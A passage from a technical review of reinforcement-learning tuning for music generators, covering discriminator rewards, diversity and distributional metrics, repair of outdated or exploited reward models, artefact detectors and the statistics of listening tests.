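The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). To calculate it for $n$ items, one fills a table $K$ with the similarity of every pair, where each item has a similarity of 1 to itself. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

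As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, the score is 1 if all items are identical and $n$ if they are completely dissimilar. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of 1.75. The GAPT paper describes its measure as the entropy, without the exponential, but this must be a slip, because an entropy of 29 would require trillions of chord sequences.

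The table gives results for melodies from the test set and from Wikifonia, a collection the researchers left out of the chord player's training.

| System | Note-in-chord ratio, test set | Note-in-chord ratio, Wikifonia | Vendi score, test set | Vendi score, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 0.362 | 29.491 | 16.401 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 0.475 | 20.968 | 8.417 |
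| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 0.447 | 20.814 | 8.034 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 0.470 | 26.645 | 11.295 |
| Real chords | 0.727 | 0.784 | 27.922 | 10.962 |

The supervised model's chords varied even more than those in real songs, because chords that clash with the melody also count as variety. Reinforcement learning without a discriminator improved harmony but made the chords much less varied. On the test set, adding the discriminator closed 82% of the resulting gap in variety between the generator and real songs.

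The gain in variety is well supported. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the average Vendi score on the test set was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, with standard deviations of at most 1.5. The discriminator also restored variety when a version of GRPO replaced PPO, raising the score from 16.9 to 26.6. However, the Vendi score is calculated from similarities produced by a chord encoder that was also part of the reward, so this measure of variety is not fully independent of training. The gain in harmony is less certain, because the average difference of 0.020 is about the size of the variation between GAPT's runs.

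The version without the discriminator still had a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for keeping its choice of each chord uncertain. But its output was no more varied than that of ReaLchords, which had no entropy bonus. An entropy bonus rewards a random wrong chord as much as a tasteful substitution, so making the bonus very strong would hurt the harmony.

The researchers conclude that the KL penalty is insufficient here, but they tested only a very weak one. At their weight of 0.001, the penalty for keeping only the safest 1% of the reference model's output would be less than 0.005 points, while the discriminator's reward can easily vary by a whole point. They don't report results for larger weights, which might have preserved more variety.

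### Twelve musicians

Twelve experienced musicians also played a keyboard with three unlabelled systems in varying order. With each system, they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the harmony matched their melody, how quickly the system adapted, and how much control and agency they felt they had.

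GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. The paper reports that it scored significantly higher than ReaLchords on speed of adaptation and on control and agency (p < 0.05). It reports no significant difference in how well the harmony matched, and none between GAPT and the supervised model. Three questions and three pairs of systems allow nine comparisons, so two results below 0.05 are only moderate evidence.

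| System | Note-in-chord ratio with musicians | Vendi score with musicians |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.448 | 12.465 |
| ReaLchords | 0.462 | 9.786 |
| GAPT | 0.467 | 11.794 |

The musicians didn't play with the version of GAPT that lacks the discriminator. Besides having no discriminator, ReaLchords was trained on one dataset instead of GAPT's three and had no entropy bonus. The ratings therefore show that musicians liked aspects of the whole system, but they don't show how much the discriminator contributed. None of the three questions covered whether the chords were varied or interesting.

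### The costs of a discriminator

A discriminator makes training less stable, because the reward changes whenever the discriminator does. The warm-up and the threshold of 1.0 worked for this chord player, but another generator may need different settings. The relative weights of the rewards matter too, as the researchers found by changing them one at a time:

| Change to the reward | Note-in-chord ratio, test set | Vendi score, test set |
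|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 26.645 |
| Discriminator's weight doubled | 0.456 | 26.317 |
| Weight of the rules doubled | 0.475 | 25.667 |
| Only the rule against invalid output kept | 0.488 | 25.072 |
| All rules removed | Output invalid | Output invalid |

Doubling the discriminator's weight reduced harmony without adding variety. The researchers attribute this to the generator optimizing for the discriminator at the expense of the melody.

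The last row is the clearest evidence that a generator can exploit a discriminator. Without rules, the generator learned to write sequences that broke the basic format, in which each chord has a start followed by a hold. Real songs never contain such sequences, so a good discriminator should have rejected them easily, but the combined reward from this discriminator and the harmony scorers still favored them. Simple rules are therefore still useful for faults that a program can check exactly.

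A discriminator also penalizes music that is unusual for its training collection, even when the music is good. GAPT's data consisted of pop and folk songs. Suppose a kind of jazz substitution appears in 0.1% of the real sequences and 2% of the generated ones. An ideal discriminator would give sequences with that substitution a reward of about 0.05, however well they fit the melody. It would not penalize a progression copied from a real song, because it checks only whether the chords look real.

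A text-to-music generator's discriminator would ideally take the prompt into account, so that it doesn't judge the output of a free jazz prompt by the standards of pop. In the GAPT study's closest test, results worsened when the discriminator saw the melody as well as the chords, with the Vendi score falling from 26.6 to 23.5 and the note-in-chord ratio from 0.497 to 0.467. The researchers suspect that the discriminator had memorised particular pairs of melodies and chords.

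All of these results concern chord symbols on a grid of sixteenth notes. No one has shown that the method works for full audio, which may be harder. Generated audio often contains faint traces of the codec or the denoising process. A discriminator could learn to detect those traces and ignore the music, and the generator would then be rewarded for hiding them rather than for composing better music.

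Results from image generation are somewhat encouraging. Mao and colleagues used the reward model as a discriminator, retraining it whenever generated images scored higher on average than reference images. In a version built on a general-purpose image encoder, people preferred the aesthetics of the tuned generator's images to those of the original's in 72.4% of comparisons. However, the reference images came from another image generator, so the method may have taught the tuned generator to imitate that model's style. For video, *SHIFT* (2026) combines an adversarial reward with a restraint based on fine-tuning.

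Directly rewarding similarity to reference music takes less compute than training a discriminator. *SymphonyGen* rewards orchestral pieces for being close to the average of a few reference tracks, as measured by a frozen encoder. This pulls every piece towards the same point, so it does not protect against loss of variety.

### Mixing in real recordings

The simplest alternative is to keep training on real music while optimising the reward. In the expert-iteration experiments with TuneJury, the generator learned from only 90 clips, all its own. Kim and colleagues suggest adding outside recordings to that set, though they didn't test this. For training over several rounds, they also suggest a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the original.

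Training on real recordings restrains the generator differently from the usual KL penalty. It reduces the KL divergence measured in the other direction, from the real data to the generator:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator. The second is the ordinary training objective of a token model, which raises the probability of real recordings. Diffusion models use an approximation of it. The direction matters because each divergence only slightly penalizes a fault that the other penalizes heavily. The table assumes that the reference model matches the real data exactly.

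| Fault | Usual KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | Training on real recordings, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| The generator keeps only the safest 1% of its range | 4.6 | Infinite |
| The generator makes 10% of its clips from sounds that real music never contains | Infinite | 0.1 |

Real recordings should therefore help most against loss of variety, while the usual penalty helps most against strange new sounds. A developer who worries about both problems can combine the two methods.

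The best evidence for this approach comes from outside music. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DDRL, a method that adds this second kind of divergence to reinforcement learning for diffusion models. DDRL's developers tested it in experiments with over a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations. In music, the closest evidence is the ICME competition entry. Its output moved closer to real music during expert iteration on a mix of almost entirely real recordings. The team didn't run the same training without those recordings, so the recordings' effect is unclear.

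The choice of recordings would matter because average scores differ widely between collections. Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to score about 219,000 tracks from seven open collections. FMA-Large, which has more than 106,000 tracks, averages −0.60, while MTG-Jamendo averages 0.52. The 90 generated clips in the first round of expert iteration averaged 0.73. Adding random FMA-Large tracks would therefore pull the generator towards music that scores lower than its own best clips, and could cancel much of the gain in reward.

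A tenth of the MTG-Jamendo tracks, more than 5,000, score above 1.93. Adding some of those would supply variety without working against the reward, although choosing them by TuneJury's score would also bring in its biases. The track scores are only roughly comparable with those of the generated clips, because they cover whole recordings and use no prompt. The developer should also leave out the MTG-Jamendo tracks that are in the Song Describer Dataset. Otherwise, the distance to that dataset would fall partly because the generator had trained on the same recordings.

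## Repairing a reward model that has been exploited or has gone out of date

Restraining the generator leaves the reward model's errors in place, so a developer may prefer to correct them. An outdated reward model misjudges music from generators released after it was trained, while an exploited one overrates the kinds of clip that optimisation against it has produced. These faults need different repairs, and most evidence on repairing an exploited reward model comes from text and images.

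### Falling accuracy on newer votes

TuneJury's training data ends in January 2026. On the 1,340 older Music Arena votes in CMI-RewardBench, it picks the winner 71.9% of the time. When Kim and colleagues tested it on 799 votes from February and March 2026, its accuracy was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. CMI-RM's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 56.1% between the same two sets of votes, so the problem isn't specific to TuneJury.

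Four of the eleven systems in the newer votes were missing from TuneJury's training data, including ACE-Step Turbo and two versions of Lyria 3. When voters rejected an ACE-Step clip, TuneJury still scored it higher than the clip they preferred 73.6% of the time. This figure can overstate the bias because it covers only the votes that ACE-Step lost. If most listeners prefer ACE-Step to a rival, even a perfect scorer will score ACE-Step higher every time and be wrong on every vote for the rival.

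New systems don't account for all of TuneJury's disagreements with voters. When voters chose a clip from MusicGen-medium, which is not one of the four new systems, TuneJury chose the other clip 83.8% of the time. The CLAP features of MusicGen-medium's clips are unusually far from those of the training clips, so the encoder may cause part of the problem.

Kim and colleagues argue that the newer votes are also harder to predict because the systems are closer in quality. The average gap between TuneJury's two scores was 1.15 on its original test pairs and 0.65 on the newer ones. But a small gap could also mean that TuneJury misses differences that listeners hear, and the easy SongEval pairs in the original test may have raised its average gap. Large gaps have also become less reliable. When the scores differed by more than 1.2, TuneJury was right 62% of the time, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula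 predicts at least 77%. Discarding pairs with small gaps would therefore recover only part of the lost accuracy.

### Correcting the scores system by system

Kim and colleagues' repair, anchor calibration, assumes that TuneJury overrates or underrates everything from one system by the same amount. If $r(a)$ is the score of clip $a$ and $\beta_{s_a}$ is the offset of the system that made it, the corrected prediction is

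$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big((r(a)-\beta_{s_a}) - (r(b)-\beta_{s_b})\big).$$

A positive offset means that TuneJury overrates the system. Adding the same number to every offset would change nothing, so the researchers fix the offset of one familiar system, the anchor, at zero. They fit the other offsets to new votes, with a penalty on large values. The fitting takes less than a second and leaves TuneJury itself unchanged.

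Suppose a clip from the anchor system scores 0.6 and a clip from a new system scores 1.0. Without a correction, the new system's clip has a predicted 60% chance of winning. If the new system's offset is 0.9, subtracting it lowers the clip's score to 0.1 and its predicted chance of winning to 38%, which makes the anchor system's clip the predicted winner.

Kim and colleagues tested this on the 598 newer votes that involved at least one familiar system, using half to fit the offsets and half to measure accuracy. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.0% with offsets fitted to ten votes, 58.1% with 30 and about 61% with 250. A network retrained from scratch with 250 of the new votes reached 57.0%, the same accuracy as fitting the offsets to ten.

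That comparison favors calibration because the retrained network learned from only 571 older Music Arena pairs plus the new ones, rather than TuneJury's full set of 17,554. The 250 new votes improved the retrained network by just 1.4 percentage points, so calibration had only a small gain to match. The 1.9-point gain from ten votes is also smaller than the sampling error on 299 test votes, which is nearly three points. The six-point gain from 250 votes is more convincing. When offsets are fitted to very few votes, each vote has a lot of influence, so a handful of false ones could distort a system's offset.

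Anchor calibration can't repair a reward model that a generator has learned to exploit. Every clip from one generator gets the same offset, which cancels out when those clips are compared. Best-of-N selection would choose the same clip, and GRPO would calculate the same advantages. Calibration is useful for comparing different systems, or for building preference pairs from several of them.

### Offsets that didn't carry over to April

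Kim and colleagues then applied the offsets from February and March to 397 votes from April 2026.

| February–March votes used to fit the offsets | Accuracy on April votes |
|---|---|
| None | 64.0% |
| 30 | 61.1% |
| 100 | 61.3% |
| 200 | 61.9% |
| 598 | 64.2% |

Small calibration sets made TuneJury worse, and the full set only restored its original performance. Offsets fitted to April's own votes didn't help either. Accuracy was 63.4% before calibration and 63.3% with 200 votes. The corrections changed accuracy on individual systems by −10 to +19 points, but these changes cancelled out.

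The offsets may partly reflect the prompts, voters and pairings of the earlier months. If they had measured a lasting bias toward each system, they should have helped in April wherever the same systems appeared. TuneJury's uncorrected accuracy was about nine points higher in April than on the 598 earlier votes, so one month's results do not reliably predict the next month's.

Kim and colleagues recommend refitting the offsets on about 100 new votes. Given the April result, a developer should hold back some votes and adopt the new offsets only if they improve accuracy on those votes. This takes several hundred votes in all, because the standard error of the accuracy is about seven percentage points with only 50 held back.

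A different encoder might help without any new votes. With the same training data, a version of TuneJury built on MuQ-MuLan scored 56.7% on the 799 newer votes, compared with 53.9% for CLAP and MERT. Developers can also check for this weakness before new systems appear by testing a scorer on generators left out of its training. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* has a harder test set of this kind, with songs from five familiar generators and six unfamiliar ones.

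### Training on outputs that fool the reward model

For an exploited reward model, the obvious repair is to find outputs that it overrates and teach it that they are bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated this for language models:

1. Choose a second reward model and put both models' scores on the same scale.
2. Train a language model, the attacker, to write answers that the first reward model scores above average and the second scores very low.
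3. Keep the answers on which the two scores differ far more than they do on ordinary answers.
4. Pair each of these with a good ordinary answer to the same prompt, and label the attacker's answer as the loser.
5. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the first reward model from scratch, and repeat.

As long as the first reward model's score $R_1$ stays above average, the attacker's reward is $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where $R_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. The large $\lambda$ matters because two reward models can disagree about an excellent answer as well as a terrible one. With the scores weighted equally, the attack's success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

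The attacker found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators judged the attacker's answer worse in 79–100% of pairs, so labelling it that way without human review was usually safe.

After two rounds, the attacker could no longer fool the retrained reward model. Language models trained against it kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, although their best results were only slightly better. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would hardly have noticed the fault or the repair.

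The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacker's answers being too similar. The method also misses any error that both reward models share, because it looks for cases where they disagree.

### Adapting this to music

No one appears to have tried this on a music reward model. The main obstacle is labelling the clips automatically. Gibberish in the middle of an answer is a fault to almost any reader, but a clip that gets very different scores from two music scorers could be a broken recording or a good piece of harsh noise music. TuneJury already gives industrial and experimental music low scores, and developers could reinforce that bias if they labelled every strange clip as a loser.

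Listeners with some knowledge of the genre would therefore have to judge the clips while seeing the prompt. The developer could limit the new training data to pairs on which the listeners clearly agree. Collecting three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs would take 25 hours of listening, at 30 seconds per judgment. Retraining a model as small as TuneJury takes minutes, so the search and the listening would take most of the time.

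The two scorers should also be as independent of each other as TuneJury and CMI-RM are. Even then, new labels can't restore information that a frozen encoder discards, or make a scorer that rates one clip at a time penalise a loss of variety.

Mao and colleagues' image method retrains the reward model against reference images without searching for failures. Applied to music, it would label the reference clip as the winner even when listeners preferred the generated one.

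*LeVo 2* (2026) renews the training data but leaves the reward model unchanged. Every 100 steps, its developers update the copy of the song generator that makes new candidates. For each set of lyrics, they take ten songs and train on the pair with the widest gap in musicality score, if the winner follows the lyrics and fits the prompt better. This keeps the pairs relevant to the current generator, but the same scorer still labels them. Choosing the widest gap among ten songs also favors songs that the scorer overrates. The developers rely on listeners and several other scorers to catch reward hacking.

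### A separate artefact detector

If optimisation keeps producing the same kind of fault, a developer can add a second scorer that checks only for that fault. The evidence for this comes from image generation. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an image generator on four different rewards: a preference score, an object detector, a measure of prompt fit, and the preference score combined with the detector. Every version produced artefacts such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining the two rewards made training steadier but didn't remove the artefacts.

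The rewards did little to discourage artefacts. Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean image and one containing artefacts. Eight existing scorers favored the clean image between 39% and 68% of the time, with ties counting as half. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because it still counts a misshapen racket as a racket.

The researchers' own detector, ArtifactReward, was right 80% of the time. It is a general vision-language model that is asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and its score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". The researchers used about 200 labelled images to improve the question without retraining the model. They had a language model review the wrong answers and reword the question. The final version includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

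The table gives the scores GPT-4o assigned to the tuned generators on one benchmark. The untuned generator scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics.

| Main reward | Realism | Realism with detector | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

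Adding ArtifactReward made the images more realistic in all three cases. It also lowered the aesthetic score in two of them, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the loss of exaggerated colors. Only AI judges scored these benchmarks, and they may miss some of the same flaws as the detector.

A music version could start from known artefacts. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) describes several in the output of ten generators, including regular spectral patterns left by upsampling, unidiomatic chord progressions and passages that no player could perform. However, the 11 detectors it tests are meant to tell AI music from human music, not good music from bad, so as rewards they would have the same weakness as a discriminator that reacts to traces of the codec.

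A useful detector would need pairs of generated clips in which listeners had marked one as faulty. Clicks, dropouts and garbled singing are good faults to label because most listeners would agree about them. Unplayable passages are a worse choice because electronic music often contains them. The detector would also need the prompt, because hiss is a fault in a string quartet but may be intended in a lo-fi track.

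### Writing a critique before scoring

A reward model might also score songs better if it had to describe them first. *MuseCritic*, from August 2026, tests this with an eight-billion-parameter audio-language model. The model takes a song and the definitions of SongEval's five dimensions, and writes a critique with a section on each dimension. It then processes the song, definitions and critique together, and a small added layer outputs five scores from 1 to 5.

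In the first stage of training, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write critiques of 2,199 SongEval songs, giving it the experts' ratings so that its comments would match them. Music experts checked every critique, and the researchers trained their model to write similar ones without the ratings. In the second stage, the model wrote its own critique of each song and learned to predict the ratings with that critique as part of its input.

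The second stage matters. When the researchers trained the scoring layer on Gemini's critiques instead, the mean squared error rose from 0.23 to 0.55. They attribute the increase to differences in wording and style. Another likely cause is that Gemini's critiques revealed the answer, so the model learned to rely too heavily on its critiques.

On 200 held-out SongEval songs, MuseCritic had a squared error of 0.232, compared with 0.288 for a version of SongEval's scorer trained on the same songs. On 733 votes from Music Arena, MuseCritic matched 71.35%, which is one more vote than CMI-RM (71.21%) and two more than SongBench (71.08%).

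The critiques contributed less than these results suggest. Without them, the squared error was 0.50, but the average rank correlation with the experts was almost unchanged (0.883 instead of 0.884). The version without critiques put the songs in nearly the same order but squeezed its scores into a narrow, high range. Rescaling its scores would remove most of the difference in error. GRPO already rescales scores within each group, so the narrow range alone should matter little in training.

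### Two training runs on Muse-0.6B

The researchers compared the two versions as rewards by tuning Muse-0.6B, a small song generator, with GRPO. Both runs used the same 500 prompts, with eight songs per prompt, and the average of the five scores as the reward. These are the results on 100 test prompts:

| Automatic score | Before tuning | Tuned without critiques | Tuned with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
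| SongEval's scorer, average of five | 3.90 | 3.94 | 3.96 |
| Audiobox, enjoyment | 7.33 | 7.38 | 7.45 |
| Audiobox, usefulness | 7.64 | 7.65 | 7.66 |
| Audiobox, production complexity | 6.37 | 6.44 | 6.52 |
| Audiobox, production quality | 8.11 | 8.10 | 8.12 |

The run with critiques did better on every measure, but the run without them achieved about two thirds of the gain on SongEval's scorer. The largest gain was in production complexity, which is a poor guide to preference. Because there was only one run of each kind and the differences were so small, a second pair of runs could reverse the result.

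The paper reports no listening test of the tuned songs, so it is unknown whether people prefer the songs made with critique-based rewards. Its human evaluation covered only the critiques, and a majority of expert reviewers accepted 96 out of 100 of them.

Both before and after tuning, the generators produced some songs that failed to end and ran on into repetitive noise. These results partly hide that fault because the researchers scored only the first four minutes of each song, to keep the failed endings from dominating the comparison. Enjoyment scores for every version were lower over whole songs than over the first four minutes, at 6.79 before tuning and 7.03 after tuning with critiques. A simple check for failed endings might improve these songs more than a better critic would.

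*MuseCritic* also leaves open whether critiques make a reward model harder to exploit. Both runs made only one pass through 500 prompts, which is too short to show which reward would fail first under heavy optimisation. The critique could become a new weakness, because the scores depend heavily on it. When the researchers swapped in a critique of a different song, the squared error rose from 0.23 to about 0.43 on average, so a generator might gain reward by producing sounds that lead to flattering critiques. Critiques also slow down scoring, since the model must write one for each of the 4,000 songs in a run like this.

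## Checking for degradation and deciding when to stop

Even with a good reward model, a developer has to decide when to stop tuning the generator and whether the tuned version is better. The reward is a poor guide to either decision, because training usually raises it whether or not the music improves.

### Why the training score cannot settle the question

Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that evaluation is circular when developers use the same scorer as both the training reward and the measure of success. They therefore recommend always reporting the scorer's result alongside a human comparison on the same clips.

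A larger test set doesn't correct for a mistaken rater. In the failed Music Flamingo run in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, the confidence intervals for the rise in the rater's own scores excluded zero. This ruled out chance as the cause, but the rater could still have been wrong.

Evaluation can also become circular again if a developer uses a held-out judge to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the generator saved during training). Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the judge's average score for each varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.08 too high on average. A developer who picks a checkpoint with one judge therefore needs another judge, or listeners, to evaluate it on new prompts.

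### A plan made before training

A developer who chooses the checks after seeing the results can nearly always find one that shows improvement, so the following procedure sets the checks in advance. It is a synthesis, and its numbers are judgment calls.

1. Set aside 200 prompts for monitoring and another 200 for the final test, and train on none of them. Use the same random seeds for the tuned and untrained generators, so that each prompt gives a direct comparison.
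2. Run the untrained generator several times with different seeds to see how much each measure varies by chance. In the rubric study, untrained MusicGen-small's average Audiobox score ranged from 6.48 to 6.51 between runs. That range is about as large as the 0.03-point gains from rubric training, although comparing clips with matching seeds removes some of the noise.
3. Choose a held-out judge of quality, a measure of prompt fit, a measure of variety such as the Vendi score, and at least two distributional distances. Set a minimum for prompt fit and for variety.
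4. Save and test checkpoints often, since several runs in the rubric study that trained for tempo, key or instruments peaked after only 20 or 40 updates.
5. Stop when the held-out judge has gone three checkpoints without improving by more than its chance variation, or when prompt fit or variety has been below its minimum at two checkpoints in a row. Keep the checkpoint that the judge scores highest among those that meet both minimums.
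6. Test that checkpoint once, on the final prompts, with a second judge and a listening test.

A simpler rule is to fix the number of updates. The rubric study, for example, evaluated all its main reinforcement-learning runs on general prompts after 125 updates. This avoids choosing a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but the model may have been better earlier in training.

The developer should also listen to clips at every checkpoint, in three ways. The first is to compare them blind with clips from the generator before reward training, using 20 randomly chosen prompts, to get a general impression. The second is to listen to the ten clips with the highest rewards, where exploitation is most likely to be audible. The third is to play ten clips from different prompts in a row, which can reveal a recurring pattern that would seem harmless in any one of them.

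### Fréchet Audio Distance and MAUVE Audio Divergence

Every distributional distance starts with an encoder that turns each generated clip and each reference clip into a list of numbers, its features. Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) then treats the features of each set as a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With $r$ for the reference set and $g$ for the generated set, the distance is

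$$\mathrm{FAD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, FAD is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If both sets have the same mean, but the reference set has a standard deviation of 1 and the generated set 0.5, FAD is 0.25. A generated set with a standard deviation of 1.5 also gets 0.25, so FAD penalises too much variety as well as too little.

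MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), which Huang and colleagues adapted from a measure for text, doesn't assume a bell curve. Let $P$ be the shares of the reference set that fall in each cluster of MERT features, and $Q$ the same shares for the generated set. For every mixture $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the method plots the point

$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right),$$

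where $c$ is a fixed constant. The first coordinate falls when the generator makes music that is rare in the reference set, and the second falls when it misses kinds of music that are common there. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve, which is 1 for identical shares and close to 0 for shares that barely overlap. MAD is $-\ln(\mathrm{MAUVE})$.

Both distances depend on the reference set and the number of clips, and FAD also depends on the developer's choice of encoder. Small sets are a particular problem for FAD because, with 512 features, its covariance matrix has more than 131,000 separate entries, which can't be estimated well from 30 or even 100 clips. For this reason, Kim and colleagues used MAD in their 30-clip experiment.

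Huang and colleagues tested both distances against listeners' ranking of seven generators. MAD ordered 17 of the 21 pairs of generators as listeners did, and FAD with its original encoder ordered 12 that way. The four pairs MAD ordered differently all included Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranked first and listeners ranked fifth. With only seven generators, MAD's agreement with listeners wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and Huang and colleagues don't recommend using MAD in place of listeners.

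### When the distances disagree

The best-of-N experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the choice of distance can matter. These are the results for MusicGen-medium, with 100 clips in each generated set and 706 reference tracks:

| Clips per prompt | FAD with CLAP features | FAD with MERT features | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.411 | 3.88 | 1.347 |
| 4 | 0.397 | 4.27 | 1.973 |
| 32 | 0.372 | 4.60 | 1.217 |

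Between N = 1 and N = 32, FAD improved by 9% with CLAP features and worsened by 19% with MERT features. Reporting only one of them could therefore change the conclusion about whether selection moved the music closer to real recordings or further away. The formula matters as well as the encoder, because MAD also uses MERT features but ended slightly better than it began, after getting much worse at N = 4.

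With the two weaker generators, AudioLDM2 and ACE-Step, both versions of FAD improved between N = 1 and N = 32. The distances may give consistent results for large improvements but conflicting results for smaller changes to music that is already fairly good. Some of the conflict could also be noise, since the covariance estimates come from only 100 generated clips. Kim and colleagues recommend looking at all three distances together.

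Encoders disagree partly because their training makes them insensitive to different things. In *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, Jeong (2026) altered speech and environmental sounds and measured how FAD changed with six encoders. With an encoder trained to transcribe speech, FAD hardly reacted to added noise. FAD reacted nine times as strongly to a one-semitone rise in pitch with an encoder trained to classify sounds as with the speech encoder. Jeong didn't test MERT or any music, so the experiment supports the general explanation but doesn't show what caused the MusicGen result.

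### Why a larger distance need not mean worse music

A reference set may not represent the kind of music the developer wants. About a fifth of the recordings in MusicCaps, a common reference set, are tagged "low quality". If a generator learned to make cleaner recordings, its output could become less like that set even as it improved.

The reference set can also differ from the generated clips in ways unrelated to quality. *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2025) compared five generators with MusicCaps. YuE and DiffRhythm, which generate songs from lyrics, were further from MusicCaps than MusicGen-large was, as measured by MAD. But their average Audiobox enjoyment scores were higher, at 7.08 and 6.81, compared with 6.77 for MusicGen-large and 6.21 for MusicCaps. Their outputs lasted about 50 and 95 seconds, while the MusicCaps clips lasted ten, so length and singing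 may explain much of the distance. The enjoyment scores are weak evidence of quality, though, because in the same study they matched only 60% of listeners' choices about musicality.

The listening test in *MR-FlowDPO* provides stronger evidence, since annotators preferred the tuned generator even though its FAD had more than doubled. Conversely, a generator with a serious fault can still have a low FAD. For example, one that copied the reference tracks would get a perfect score.

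If MAD rises, the developer can find the clusters whose share of generated clips grew most and listen to clips from them. If the clips repeat the same few patterns, the generator's output has become less varied. If they are varied and well made but of a kind that is rare in the reference set, the rise is probably harmless.

### A listening test with 52 judgments

*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* reports a listening test of its best run, the one where Qwen3-Omni rated each criterion separately. For each of 40 prompts that didn't mention vocals, the researchers generated a 30-second clip with the untuned ACE-Step and another with the tuned version, using the same seed. Listeners saw the prompt, heard the two clips in random order and chose the one they preferred overall, or said they had no preference.

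Seven listeners made 52 judgments and chose the tuned version in 36 of them, or 69%. The 95% interval ran from 48% to 89%, which includes an even split, even though a sign test gave p = 0.008.

The two results depend on different assumptions. The sign test treats the 52 judgments as independent coin tosses and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 36 to 16. But the listeners made an average of more than seven judgments each. If one of them strongly disliked a harshness in the untrained generator's sound, all of that person's choices might go the same way, and they would be weak evidence about anyone else's preferences. Treating such choices as independent makes the p-value too small.

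The researchers calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original listeners and prompts. If a few listeners account for most of the wins, the result changes a lot depending on how often they are drawn. Treating all 52 judgments as independent, as a standard calculation does, gives a much narrower interval, from 57% to 82%.

However, the bootstrap interval may be too wide. If the researchers resampled listeners and prompts at the same time, each judgment's weight was the product of two random counts, which varies more than either count alone. With seven listeners and 40 prompts, this method would give an interval of roughly 49–90% even if all the judgments were independent. The reported interval therefore allows for differences between listeners, but its width isn't evidence that they differed.

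The test is encouraging, but a wider group might not prefer the tuned version. A count of each listener's choices would help. If listeners in general had no preference, all seven would lean the same way only 1.6% of the time, and at least six would do so 12.5% of the time.

The paper also doesn't explain why there were only 52 judgments. The protocol had each listener rate between 10 and 40 pairs, which would make at least 70. The total may leave out answers of "no preference". If so, there were at least 18 of them, and the tuned version won at most 51% of all comparisons, though it still won more than twice as many as it lost.

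### How many judgments are enough

A developer can work out the size of a listening test in advance. Suppose listeners really prefer the tuned generator with probability $p$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of independent judgments is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

For a true preference of 60%, this gives 194 independent judgments. With only 52, a test would detect that preference about a quarter of the time. The tuned version would need at least 34 wins out of 52, or 65%, for a significant result, so every significant win would exaggerate a true preference of 60%.

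The developer needs more judgments when each listener makes several. If each listener makes $m$ judgments and any two by the same listener have a correlation of $\rho$, the number needed is $n$ multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The last column below assumes ten judgments per listener and a correlation of 0.1.

| True preference for the tuned version | Independent judgments | With ten judgments per listener |
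|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,490 |
| 60% | 194 | 369 |
| 70% | 47 | 90 |

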